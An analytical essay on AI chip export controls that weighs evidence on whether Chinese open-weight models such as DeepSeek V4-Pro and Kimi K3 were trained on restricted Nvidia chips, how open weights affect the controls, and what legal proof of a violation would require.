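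DePue's summary says that the fingerprint supports the conclusion that Blackwells did the training "without proving" it. But the report's first main finding, that the six models "read as Blackwell-trained", goes further. Press reports mostly adopted the stronger version. *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*, in Tom's Hardware, attributes the training claim to the researchers in its headline and calls the evidence strong. *Leading Chinese AI Models Were Trained on Nvidia Chips* (Barmann, 2026) also puts the claim in its headline. Owen noticed the same difference between DePue's report and TechCrunch's article about it.

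Some articles were more careful further down. Сизов (2026), in the InternetUA article *Заборонені чіпи Nvidia стоять за найпотужнішими моделями штучного інтелекту в Китаї*, first describes the models as trained on restricted chips, but then explains that the labs may not have trained them entirely on Nvidia chips. The article adds that nobody necessarily broke export law, because the chips could have been in a data centre outside China.

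A B300 produces exactly the same numbers in Bangkok as in Shanghai, whether the lab owns it, rents it or bought it from a smuggler. But the fingerprint does narrow down the product, which can help in judging other accounts. For instance, K3's 152 cores fit Michael Kratsios's statement about GB300 servers better than the report that Moonshot linked eight-chip servers, which normally contain B200s or B300s.

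Labs could easily stop leaving this fingerprint, which is a side effect of common software. They could generate the starting values in a way that doesn't depend on the chip, without making the model any worse. Now that DePue has published the method, a lab that wants to hide its chips has a strong reason to do this. A new model with no fingerprint, or with a Hopper fingerprint, will therefore be weak evidence that its developer had no Blackwells. A Blackwell fingerprint will still be informative, because a Chinese lab has little reason to fake one. Labs also can't remove the fingerprint from models they have already released, because anyone who downloaded the original weights can still test them.

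## Whether a model's capability shows that it used controlled chips

Many people who have never examined a model's weights still conclude that its maker used restricted chips, because the model seems too good to explain otherwise. Spelled out, their argument has three premises:

1. The model reaches a certain capability.
2. With the methods the lab had, that capability needs at least a certain amount of training compute.
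3. The lab could not have got that much compute from chips it was allowed to use.

The conclusion is that the lab used controlled chips. "Controlled" here has to mean that the chips already needed a licence when the lab obtained them, since otherwise H800s bought lawfully in 2023 would count.

### How good the models are

DeepSeek's own results put V4-Pro roughly level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, both about two months old at the time. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), ran nine benchmarks and instead found V4-Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old. Results on six of the nine benchmarks show why the two assessments differ.

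| Benchmark | Subject | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Computer security | 32% | 46% | 71% |

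V4-Pro does well on the public tests in the first three rows but falls well behind on PortBench and on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles CAISI used, neither of which is public. A lab can tune a model for public tests, and questions from those tests can leak into the model's training data.

CAISI combined the scores using a method from educational testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ:

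probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A computer finds the model abilities and task difficulties that together best fit all the results. On CAISI's scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. V4-Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 999 and GPT-5.5 1,260. On a task that V4-Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

CAISI's estimate deserves more weight than DeepSeek's, even though CAISI is part of the government that imposed the chip controls and so isn't neutral. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly.

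Moonshot published 35 benchmark results for Kimi K3. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Two-thirds of the benchmarks tested vision or multi-step tasks. None tested computer security, and scaling01 found no serious test of mathematics.

Outside tests largely confirm Moonshot's results for everyday work. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, rated K3 comparable to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 but behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 did much worse in the subjects Moonshot left out. It solved about 39% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a test of expert-level mathematics on which some American models score close to 90%, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment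 of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a test with 41 security flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious kind of attack, whereas the best models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

How far K3 was behind therefore depends on the test. scaling01 gets 1.2 to 1.6 months from Artificial Analysis's index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months from a preliminary score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines benchmarks much as CAISI does. Nathan Lambert (2026) suggested three to five months in *Kimi K3: The open-weights escalation*. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind since 2023. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, reports that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor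 of two, so all of these estimates could be too low. But it also warns that private tests may overstate the gap if companies host the open models badly.

It is safe to accept Premise 1 if it means only that V4-Pro and K3 are strong models. But anyone who relies on the labs' own scores will probably look for more compute than the models needed.

### How much compute a capability needs

Premise 2 requires a minimum amount of compute, and the minimum keeps falling as methods improve. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. After t months:

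compute needed = original compute × 2^(−t/8)

At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁵ FLOP one year takes about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP the next. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text. Progress since 2023 may have been faster or slower. Epoch AI's published ECI scores and training compute estimates give a rough check on newer models.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI score |
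|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 139 |
| DeepSeek-V3, updated version | March 2025 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 137 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 140 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145 |

The formula predicts that two years after GPT-4's release, a lab could match it with about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The updated V3 used slightly more compute than that and scored 11 points higher than GPT-4, so the eight-month figure looks reasonable or even a little slow.

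The bigger problem is that models with similar scores can take very different amounts of compute to train. R1 and Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, came out a month apart with almost the same score, but Grok 3 took nearly 90 times as much compute. R1 makes up some of the difference by writing out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, which takes more compute each time someone uses it. Still, an estimate of R1's compute based on Grok 3's would have implied a cluster of about 175,000 chips instead of 2,000. This efficiency isn't unique to Chinese labs, since gpt-oss-120b scored about as well as R1 with a similar amount of compute.

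Moonshot AI reports a 2.5-fold efficiency gain from K2 to K3, which is ordinary by this standard and so easier to believe. K3 came out a year after K2, and a doubling every eight months gives a factor of 2.8 over a year. The gain doesn't remove the need for chips. Based on the figures in *Kimi K2*, pretraining K2 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. K3 took roughly three to seven times that, depending on how many tokens Moonshot used, so extra compute probably contributed more than better methods did.

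### What distillation could explain

A lab can skip some trial and error by training its model on a stronger model's answers or by having the stronger model grade the weaker one's attempts. This reduces the compute it needs, which weakens premise 2.

Anthropic has accused Chinese labs of distilling its models, Axios reports. In a February 2026 statement, the company counted more than 16 million exchanges by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed about 3.4 million of those exchanges to Moonshot. In July, US officials accused Moonshot of "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" of models including Fable 5, according to *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026). Greg Brockman of OpenAI, which would have had an interest in making a similar accusation, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled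 OpenAI's models, according to *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation* (Constantin, 2026).

Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, so Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. Pretraining takes months and must have begun before Fable's release, as Xian implies, but Moonshot could still have used Fable's answers in the last weeks of post-training. The window may also have been longer, because scaling01 dates Fable's launch to 37 days before K3's. Anthropic's February accusation concerned earlier models.

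Several experts argued that same month that distillation doesn't explain K3. Stephen Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University, pointed to Moonshot's published research on new forms of attention and called K3 an original architecture built from scratch, according to Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese government newspaper. It also cites Lambert, who thinks Chinese companies are as good at building models as the leading American ones. Both are good reasons to think K3 isn't merely a copy. But distillation provides training data, and a lab can train an original architecture on another model's answers. Moonshot keeps its training data private, so its technical papers can't settle the question.

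If Moonshot's alleged 3.4 million distillation exchanges produced 5,000 tokens each, they would total 17 billion tokens, or about a thousandth of the 15.5 trillion on which Moonshot pretrained K2. That is too little to replace pretraining, but it could be very valuable in post-training, where a model can learn a great deal from a few billion tokens of well-solved problems. It could also reduce the amount of reinforcement learning and experimentation a lab needs to do.

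K3's results are uneven, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain its weakness in computer security. If American models refuse to write attacks for ordinary users, a lab copying their answers would get few examples of attacks. But Moonshot may instead have concentrated on coding and office tasks, which more customers pay for.

US officials have accused Moonshot of both distillation and using Blackwell chips. Both accusations may well be true, but the more of K3's capability comes from distillation, the less that capability shows about the chips used to train it. An investigator can avoid this problem with an open-weight model by estimating training compute from its active parameters and training tokens rather than from its capability.

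### Chips the labs could use lawfully

That estimate for V4-Pro is just under 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek has disclosed that it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. At 35% utilization, that cluster could have completed V4-Pro's pretraining in about 158 days, which is less than the 16 months between the two models' releases. This would have been slow and would have left the cluster unavailable for other work, but if DeepSeek bought those chips before the 2023 limits, premise 3 is false for V4-Pro's pretraining.

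DeepSeek could also have used H20s bought before April 2025. Their fast memory makes them well suited to inference and to generating attempts for reinforcement learning, so using them would have freed the H800s for pretraining. Licensed H200s came too late for most of V4's development, but they could have helped with K3. Ryan Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 entered China legally. That would be enough for seven clusters that could each pretrain V4-Pro in two months. Nobody has published how many went to Moonshot, if any.

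Premise 3 is ambiguous because it's unclear whether "allowed" covers Blackwells rented abroad before November 2026. If it does, the premise is even harder to defend. If it doesn't, the conclusion may be true even of a lab that obeyed every rule.

DeepSeek probably did use Blackwells for V4-Pro, given the fingerprint in the model's weights, but the model's capability is a poor reason to believe it.

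The argument would be much stronger for a larger model. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need more than 550,000 H800s for two months, far more than any Chinese lab is known to have. If a Chinese lab released a model whose parameter count and training tokens implied that total, the lab could hardly have trained it on older lawful chips, and the remaining question would be whether it could have used Chinese chips.

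### Training on Chinese chips

Meituan's LongCat-2.0 may be one example, since Unemployment Labs found no Nvidia fingerprint in it. But Meituan's phrase "AI ASIC superpods" doesn't name a manufacturer, and Google's AI chips are also ASICs. Huawei calls its large clusters "SuperPoDs", so the phrase suggests a Chinese supplier, but the weights can't confirm this.

Zhipu said in January 2026 that it had trained GLM-Image, an image-generation model, entirely on Huawei chips. GLM-Image has about 16 billion parameters, about 1% of V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion. About 9 billion of them started from an earlier Zhipu language model, so the claim may not cover all of its training. Zhipu has also disclosed in its training documentation that it used Huawei's Ascend chips, but its newest readable language models match Nvidia's Hopper chips. Zhipu may have used both kinds of chip, but the evidence doesn't show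 that it can make its leading language models without Nvidia's.

Huawei gave more technical detail about its own model. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes training a model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 Ascend chips at 30% utilization, not far below the 35% that DeepSeek's figures imply for V3. Huawei wants to sell these chips, and its engineers know them better than any customer does. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Ascends, run into persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia chips for training, while still using Huawei's for inference.

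China makes enough AI chips for a few such projects. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. In 16-bit arithmetic, those would equal roughly 190,000 to 205,000 Blackwells. The Institute for Progress's estimate implies somewhat fewer, 70,000 to 140,000. Even 70,000 is 28 times the 2,500 Blackwells at the top of DePue's best estimate for V4-Pro. But the whole country has to share these chips, and most of the demand comes from companies serving users.

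So a Chinese lab could probably have trained a model like V4-Pro on Chinese chips in 2026, with more engineering and more delays. That is enough to reject premise 3 as a claim about what was possible, but it is much weaker evidence about which chips DeepSeek used.

### How much later the models would have come

Chips that a lab could not legally buy may have helped it a great deal, even if it could have built its model without them. How much they helped depends on what the lab would have done instead.

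If DeepSeek had fallen back on its 2,048 H800s for V4-Pro, pretraining would have taken about five months instead of two or three. The model would have been released two or three months later and been just as capable. This is close to the best case, because it assumes that the H800s were available and that only the final training run was affected.

Suppose instead that the lab had half as much compute for everything, including experiments, and could not run for longer. It would then have to wait until better methods halved the compute it needed. At the rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, the delay is:

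delay = 8 months × log₂(compute with the chips ÷ compute without them)

Having half the compute delays a lab by about 8 months, with a range of 5 to 14, and having a quarter delays it by 16 months. The lab might shorten the delay by training for longer and by adopting methods other labs had published. The delay might also be longer than the formula predicts, because developing better methods requires compute too.

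The controls therefore probably delay models like V4-Pro and K3 by between a few months and about a year. Moonshot's reported forecast that the gap between its major releases will double is at the upper end of that range. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible lag behind competitors at up to nine months, but attributes it to export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation together, so the figure can't be used as an estimate for the controls alone.

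### Comparing Blackwell and Hopper models

Observing the effect would be better than calculating it. Some Chinese models match Blackwell and others from the same months match Hopper, so one could compare their scores. The obvious pair is Kimi K3, which matches Blackwell, and GLM-5.2, released about a month earlier by Zhipu, whose newest readable models match Hopper.

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
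| Artificial Analysis index | 57 | 51 |
| GDPval-AA v2, professional tasks (Elo rating) | 1,668 | 1,514 |
| ExploitBench, attacks on Chrome's JavaScript software | 32% | 24% |
| Simulated attack on a company network, average step reached out of 32 | 17 | 11 |

K3 scores higher in every row, but other pairs of models show the opposite pattern. GLM-5.2 was the closest open-weight model to K3 on Artificial Analysis's index, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. It therefore scored higher than DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which matches Blackwell. By October, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 led all open-weight models, including K3, on Epoch AI's index of security skills.

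None of these comparisons is strong evidence, because a lab that can afford better chips can also afford better researchers, more data and longer training runs. If K3 is better because of its staff or data, it would be wrong to attribute the difference to its chips. Labs may also reserve their best chips for their most ambitious models, which would have been better anyway.

The fingerprint also shows the type of chip but not the quantity, so a Hopper-matched model may have taken more compute than a Blackwell-matched one. Hopper-matched models are an unreliable control group because, if Zhipu's Hopper chips were smuggled, both labs in the comparison used restricted chips.

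Comparing models from the same lab removes some of these problems. Ant Group released Ling-3.0-flash in August 2026 and Ling-3.1-flash in October, and only the second matches Blackwell. The company's staff and finances can't have changed much in two months, but the second model may have had better data and training methods, as new versions usually do.

Another approach is to look for a jump in the trend when labs switched to Blackwell. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On Kimi K3* that K3's preliminary ECI score is exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. This might mean Blackwells made little difference. But progress usually depends on labs adding compute with each generation, so Moonshot might equally have fallen below the line without them.

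## Whether publishing weights defeats the controls

Even if Chinese labs had trained all their models on chips they were allowed to use, publishing the weights might still defeat the purpose of the controls. A lab only has to train a model once, and the resulting file can cross any border because the export regulations don't cover published weights. Anyone who downloads it gets the model's capabilities without needing the chips used to train it. On this argument, restricting chip sales doesn't control who has those capabilities.

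The premises about the file are hard to dispute. Pretraining DeepSeek's V4-Pro took nearly 10²⁵ FLOP, and its weights take up 0.8 to 1.6 terabytes at four to eight bits each, which fits on one hard drive. The conclusion is less secure because capability is a matter of degree. The number of people a model can serve, and how long it can work on each problem, still depend on the chips that run it.

### Running the weights inside China

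A Chinese lab that trains a model abroad can run it at home whether or not it publishes the weights, but publication matters for everyone else in China. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) point out that government offices, banks and the military can run published weights offline on classified data, and no foreign provider can cut them off.

The chip rules hinder running a model less than training one, because they mainly limit arithmetic speed. To write one token for one user, a chip must read the active weights from its memory but does only a couple of operations with each, so memory speed matters more. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) reports tests on H20s, which Chinese companies could buy without a licence until April 2025. A server with eight H20s wrote up to 271 tokens per second for a single user, while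 the best reported result on B300s was 384. In the number formats used, the B300 has about 46 times the H20's peak arithmetic speed but only 1.67 times its memory bandwidth.

The engineers also improved the software, which raised the output of each H20 from 320 to 703 tokens per second with 32 short requests running at once. When the weights are public, anyone can do this kind of work, so the developer doesn't have to do it all.

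Huawei's chips can run V4 too. Chow and Chen report in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model* that Huawei announced support within hours of the model's release. The two companies had worked together beforehand, so Huawei's support didn't depend on the weights being published. However, DeepSeek warned that it couldn't serve V4 at full capacity until Huawei shipped its new Ascend 950PR systems in large numbers later in the year.

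### Building on another lab's model

A lab that starts from another lab's published weights instead of random ones doesn't have to repeat that lab's pretraining. The best-documented example comes from the American company that makes the coding tool Cursor. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company compared several base models and chose Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The company continued the model's pretraining on data dominated by code, then used reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks.

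Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, said that about a quarter of the compute for Composer 2 came from the Kimi base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). If K2.5 took at least as much compute as K2, Cursor saved at least 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by building on it. The 2,048 H800s on which DeepSeek trained V3 would take about 49 days to do that much computation at 35% utilization. But Robinson's ratio implies that Cursor itself used three times as much compute, or about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is close to the total for V4-Pro's pretraining. Cursor did the continued pretraining on B300s, which are export-controlled.

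According to *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026), Cursor used the same Kimi weights for Composer 2.5, released two months later, but supplied 85% of the total compute. The base's share fell from about 25% to 15%. A free base saves a fixed amount of compute, which matters less as companies use more compute for later training.

Less ambitious users can save nearly all the training compute by starting from published weights. Cheung and Wang report that developers have made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, most of which presumably took very little compute. Chinese labs could also avoid duplicating one another's work. Four labs that each pretrained a model like K2 would use 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total. If three of them adopted the fourth's weights instead, they would together save 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But the leading Chinese labs mostly pretrain their own models.

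Chinese labs can also use weights that American companies publish. Training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a Chinese lab that builds on the model benefits from that computation without using an American chip. The benefit is limited because OpenAI and Google keep their most capable models closed.

### Hosting on other companies' chips

Demand for K3 came close to the limits of Moonshot's capacity within 48 hours of the model's release in July 2026, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026). Moonshot paused new subscriptions, and about a week later it published the weights as planned. Anyone with enough hardware could then offer K3 to customers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, says that releasing weights can "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that other companies have built (quoted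 in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, Krywko, 2026).

Cursor, for example, accessed Moonshot's K2.5 through a platform run by Fireworks AI, an American company, according to a Moonshot statement quoted by Willison (2026). Cursor's programmers could therefore use a Chinese model heavily without using any of Moonshot's chips.

How many chips this saves depends on the customer. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on infrastructure in the United States, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). In the LMSYS tests, an eight-chip H20 server handling many requests at once generated up to 4,670 tokens per second, or about 400 million a day. At that rate, one server could generate all the assistant's output if each interaction required 5,000 output tokens, but coding agents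 need far more tokens.

Outside hosting also saves chips for Moonshot or Alibaba only if the customer would otherwise have used the developer's own service, and many wouldn't have. Li Zixuan, a director at Zhipu, said that a Chinese company has to publish its models to enter the American market because "people just don't accept your API", meaning paid access to a model on the company's own servers. For such customers, outside hosting spreads the model but doesn't free any of the developer's chips.

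Publishing weights can bring in money, though. Webster (2026) reports in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Moonshot and then Alibaba sought a share of outside hosts' revenue. That income could help pay for research, but it doesn't give Moonshot permission to buy Blackwell chips, and the hosts are using their own chips to run the current model rather than train the next one.

### How many chips it takes to serve a model

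The LMSYS results make it possible to estimate what a Chinese company would need to serve V4-Pro on H20s. An eight-chip server can read up to 8,450 tokens per second or write up to 4,670. The next table assumes a million users a day and uses illustrative token counts. It compares ordinary chat with agents, which work through long tasks by repeatedly reading files, calling tools and checking results.

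| | Chat | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens read per user per day | 20,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Tokens written per user per day | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| H20s needed for reading | 220 | 11,000 |
| H20s needed for writing | 200 | 2,000 |
| Total | about 420 | about 13,000 |

A million chat users need little hardware. The same number of agent users need about a third of the 36,000 H20s that could pretrain V4-Pro in 60 days, and they need them for as long as the service runs. Agents often process the same text repeatedly, and a server can store the results. If that eliminates 90% of the input processing, the total falls to about 3,100 chips. A real service could need more, because these estimates use the best speeds in the tests and real demand has peaks. Long texts also reduce speed. With a million tokens of context, each H20 generated only 177 tokens per second, a quarter of its speed on short texts.

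Cost is less of a problem. At $2 per GPU-hour, the price DeepSeek assumed for the faster H800, the server costs $16 an hour and generates about 16.8 million tokens in that time, or roughly $0.95 per million tokens. DeepSeek was charging $3.48 per million in April 2026, according to Fortune. Even allowing for idle time and the cost of processing input, a company with H20s could probably serve V4-Pro at a profit, but it would have difficulty getting more chips when demand grew.

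Huxiu's *KIMI之殇* (2026) reports that models in China processed about 500 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, nearly four times as many as in December 2025. At the LMSYS reading speed, a model the size of V4-Pro would need over five million H20s to handle that volume. The true requirement is much lower, because many of the tokens go through smaller models or repeat earlier input, but a few servers clearly couldn't meet it. After Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, some subscribers complained that a few complex tasks nearly exhausted their allowance. Huxiu describes research as competing with serving customers for the same chips.

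### The same weights with more computing power

Two users with the same weights can get different performance from them, because a reasoning model often does better when it has more time to work or can make several attempts. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites estimates that using ten times as much compute on a task can improve performance as much as training a model with 3 to 10 times as much compute. If progress comes increasingly from compute used to run models, open weights will matter less and access to chips will matter more.

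Reinforcement learning adds to the demand for chips. Ord notes that xAI reportedly used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining when it developed Grok 4. A lab that downloads a strong base model can skip pretraining but still needs chips for reinforcement learning.

Ord also identifies an exception for someone who wants excellent results on only a few tasks, such as planning a biological attack. They don't have to serve millions of users, so they can use all their compute on those tasks. The same applies to a military unit looking for flaws in one piece of software. One H20 server can run V4-Pro, although it can handle only one request at a time when the context is a million tokens long. The chip controls do little to stop a government from using a published model at that scale.

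### How quickly a published model loses its value

Better training methods reduce the value of a downloaded model. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP could be matched using about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP after eight months and 1.1 × 10²⁴ after a year. The downloaded model still works as well as before, which is enough for summarising customer complaints, but it is less useful to a lab competing with the newest American models.

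Staying competitive requires training a successor, and publishing the old model doesn't provide the chips for that. Before the November 2026 restrictions, the Institute for Progress projected that the overseas computing power available to Chinese companies would grow from the equivalent of one million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. Kok and colleagues report that after the restrictions, bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that was to serve ByteDance. Chinese-made chips are also scarce. Benjamin Ho of Maybank told Kok and colleagues that DeepSeek and other buyers face waits of more than a year for the latest ones, and that he expects new models to appear much more slowly.

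### What analysts conclude

Cheung and Wang think open release offsets "some" of the effect of the chip controls. They say China can't match American spending on hardware, so its labs publish their models and let developers around the world improve them. Chan makes a similar point about hosting, but he says the chip restrictions only partly explain why Chinese companies favour open weights.

An article in Just Security goes further, arguing that China's progress in open-weight AI has exposed the limits of a strategy based on denying it technology. CEPA, a Washington think tank, has published a similar view. These arguments are partly about what a lab can build under the controls, which is separate from the effect of publishing the weights. K3 would have had the same test scores if Moonshot had kept it closed. A commentator named Somaia, quoted by The Decoder, argues that a small lab can find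 ways to build a leading model with less computing power, though it may not have the money to run that model for customers. That leaves the controls with considerable influence over who can use the model at scale.

Chinese executives' remarks support the view that the controls still constrain Chinese developers. Cheung and Wang report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result. Founders seeking money have a reason to emphasise a shortage, but Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie has also said that the gap with American models may not have narrowed. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

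Much of this disagreement comes from different ideas of what the controls are for. The controls can limit how widely Chinese companies deploy AI and how soon they train something better, but they can't keep a published model from an army or a hacking group that needs only a few servers to run it. Publishing weights weakens the limit on deployment mainly outside China, where other companies supply the chips, and helps Chinese companies much less with training their next model.

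American policymakers are also starting to address the use of Chinese models. In a November 2026 report, the chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China warned that American companies were becoming dependent on Chinese open-weight models. They proposed building American alternatives and barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The Trump administration has reportedly considered an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models (Lawfare). The order could deprive Chinese developers of some of the world's largest hosts, but companies in other countries could still download the weights and offer the same models.

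## What proof of a violation would require

Congress can bar Chinese models from federal contracts without showing that anyone broke an export rule. Showing that a lab trained a particular model on illegally supplied chips is much harder, because it requires proving five facts about the same chips.

| What has to be shown | Evidence that bears on it | Evidence that doesn't, or hardly does |
|---|---|---|
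| The lab trained this model on this type of chip | Hardware fingerprint, training logs, the lab's own account | Test scores, estimates of training compute |
| Those chips were in a known place under a known party's control | Serial numbers read on site, location checks, leases | The fingerprint, the lab's home address |
| They got there, or the lab used them, through a particular transaction | Invoices, shipping papers, rental contracts, payments | National trade statistics, estimates of total smuggling |
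| The transaction needed a licence on that date and had none | The chip's specifications, the buyer's ultimate parent, the rules of that date, BIS's licence records | Today's rules, a headline about "banned" chips |
| Someone had the required knowledge | Messages, false papers, ignored warnings | The mere fact that chips reached China |

The public evidence covers different parts of the proof for different chips, so it doesn't add up to one complete case. Serial numbers connect the Blackwell system in Shanghai to a sale in Malaysia, and its onward shipment would have needed a licence, but nobody has connected the system to a model. The fingerprint in Kimi K3's starting weights matches a GB200 or GB300, but nobody has published a serial number, an address or an invoice for the chips.

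The facts that must be proved also depend on who is accused. A prosecutor can prove a smuggling case without mentioning any AI model. The liability of a lab that only used smuggled chips depends on what it knew, because the export regulations forbid anyone to buy, store or use a product knowing that it was exported illegally. Moonshot reportedly trained K3 on chips belonging to two other Chinese firms, and it may or may not have known how those firms got them.

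### How much proof is enough

| Decision | Who makes it | Standard | Does knowledge matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| News report | Editors | No legal standard beyond libel law | No |
| Entity List | Committee of officials from several departments | Reasonable cause to believe | No |
| Civil penalty | BIS, after a hearing before an administrative judge if the accused contests it | More likely than not | Only if the rule in question mentions it |
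| Criminal conviction | Jury, or a judge after a guilty plea | Beyond reasonable doubt | Yes, the violation must be wilful |

Under the regulations, the committee can add a company to the Entity List by majority vote, based on "specific and articulable facts" that the company has acted against US security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. The company gets no hearing beforehand.

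A civil penalty requires a violation. The statutory maximum is the greater of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. If BIS can show that a dealer probably sent $10 million of B200s straight to China without a licence, it could fine the dealer up to $20 million, even if the dealer had never heard of the rule. Rentals are harder to penalise because the remote-access rule depends on the supplier's "knowledge", which BIS would have to prove even in a civil case.

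In broad terms, a conviction requires that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. False papers are so useful to prosecutors because they help prove this knowledge. The owner of Hao Global, for example, labelled H100s "adapter modules", and it's hard to think of an innocent reason for doing so.

A chip remains subject to American law after it is resold: "the law follows the goods" (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026). *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, the source of that quote, explains that BIS can impose civil penalties on foreigners by itself, whereas a criminal case needs an arrest and usually an extradition. The United States has no extradition treaty with China. If it ever acts against DeepSeek or Moonshot, it will therefore most likely use the Entity List, which requires the least proof.

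### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. You multiply the initial probability of each explanation by the chance of seeing the evidence if that explanation is true, then rescale the results to add up to 100%. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| | No Blackwells | Blackwells smuggled into China | Blackwells rented abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
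| Probability before the test | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of a Blackwell fingerprint | 0.1% | 95% | 95% |
| The two multiplied | 0.08% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Probability after the test | 0.4% | 49.8% | 49.8% |

The probability that the lab used Blackwells rises from 20% to 99.6%. Smuggling and rental are still equally likely, because a given chip produces the same starting weights whether it was smuggled or rented. A more precise test wouldn't distinguish between them, since even with a one-in-a-billion chance of a false match, each would end up at 50%.

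Now suppose an investigator finds a kind of shipping record that would turn up in 20% of smuggling cases but only 2% of other cases. The probability of smuggling rises to about 91%. That would be enough for a civil penalty if the other facts were equally well established, but a jury should hesitate to convict on it.

A fingerprint match to the GB200 or GB300 may slightly favour rental over smuggling, because the eight-chip servers that DeepSeek's smugglers reportedly used don't normally hold those chips. If such a match were twice as likely with rental as with smuggling, the 50–50 split would become 67–33 in favour of rental. The ratio can't be very large, though, because a 72-chip system turned up in Shanghai.

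Even when each fact is likely, it can be much less likely that all of them are true. If each of the five facts has a probability of 90% given the ones before it, the probability that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

### Tracing the chips

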